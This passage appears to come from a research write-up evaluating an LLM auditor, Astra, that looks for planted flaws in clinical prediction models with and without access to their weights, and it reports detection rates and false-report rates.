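Access to internals added nothing measurable. The table shows the strength of the planted relationship in Astra's description of the network, divided by its true strength. A value of 1 means the two strengths are equal, and each cell covers three runs.

| Network and relationship | Weights and predictions | Predictions only |
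|---|---|---|
| 3,457 weights, threshold | 1.02 to 1.03 | 1.03 to 1.07 |
| 3,457 weights, interaction | 0.97 to 1.03 | 1.02 to 1.10 |
| 38,401 weights, threshold | 1.00 to 1.02 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| 38,401 weights, interaction | 0.98 to 1.08 | 0.97 |

In all three runs with weights and all three without, Astra also found a group of patients whose risk the network underestimated. Astra became unreliable when it had the weights in its prompt but no calculator. The weights determine every prediction, but an auditor can only get those predictions by doing the arithmetic. On the network with 3,457 weights, Astra recovered the interaction in only one of three runs under the standard instructions.

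The weights might have been more useful if queries had been limited. A single program could request thousands of predictions, which is plenty for a smooth function of 20 inputs. In Pando, where the auditor had only a few examples, information from inside the model was more useful, but it became less useful as the number of examples grew.

In a larger study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the same researchers (Liu and Yang, 2026) trained eight models on real patient records from a stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies, for example by reversing the effect of a risk factor. With queries alone, Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script the researchers wrote for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

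Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described real but very small effects. About 15% of the checked reports described something the program could not find in the model. The planted flaw was nearly always first on the list, so a user who read only the first item would usually have found it. But on clean models the first item was often wrong, and the user could not have known this from the list alone.

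The researchers loaded the weights for only two of the 32 models, both neural networks without a planted flaw. Astra's simplified versions of these networks reproduced 95.1% of the variation in their outputs with the weights and 94.7% without them. This suggests that weights add little to a description of a small network. The test cannot show whether weights help to find flaws, because neither network had a planted one. Queries alone had already exposed 23 of the 24 planted flaws, so the weights could have helped to find at most one more.
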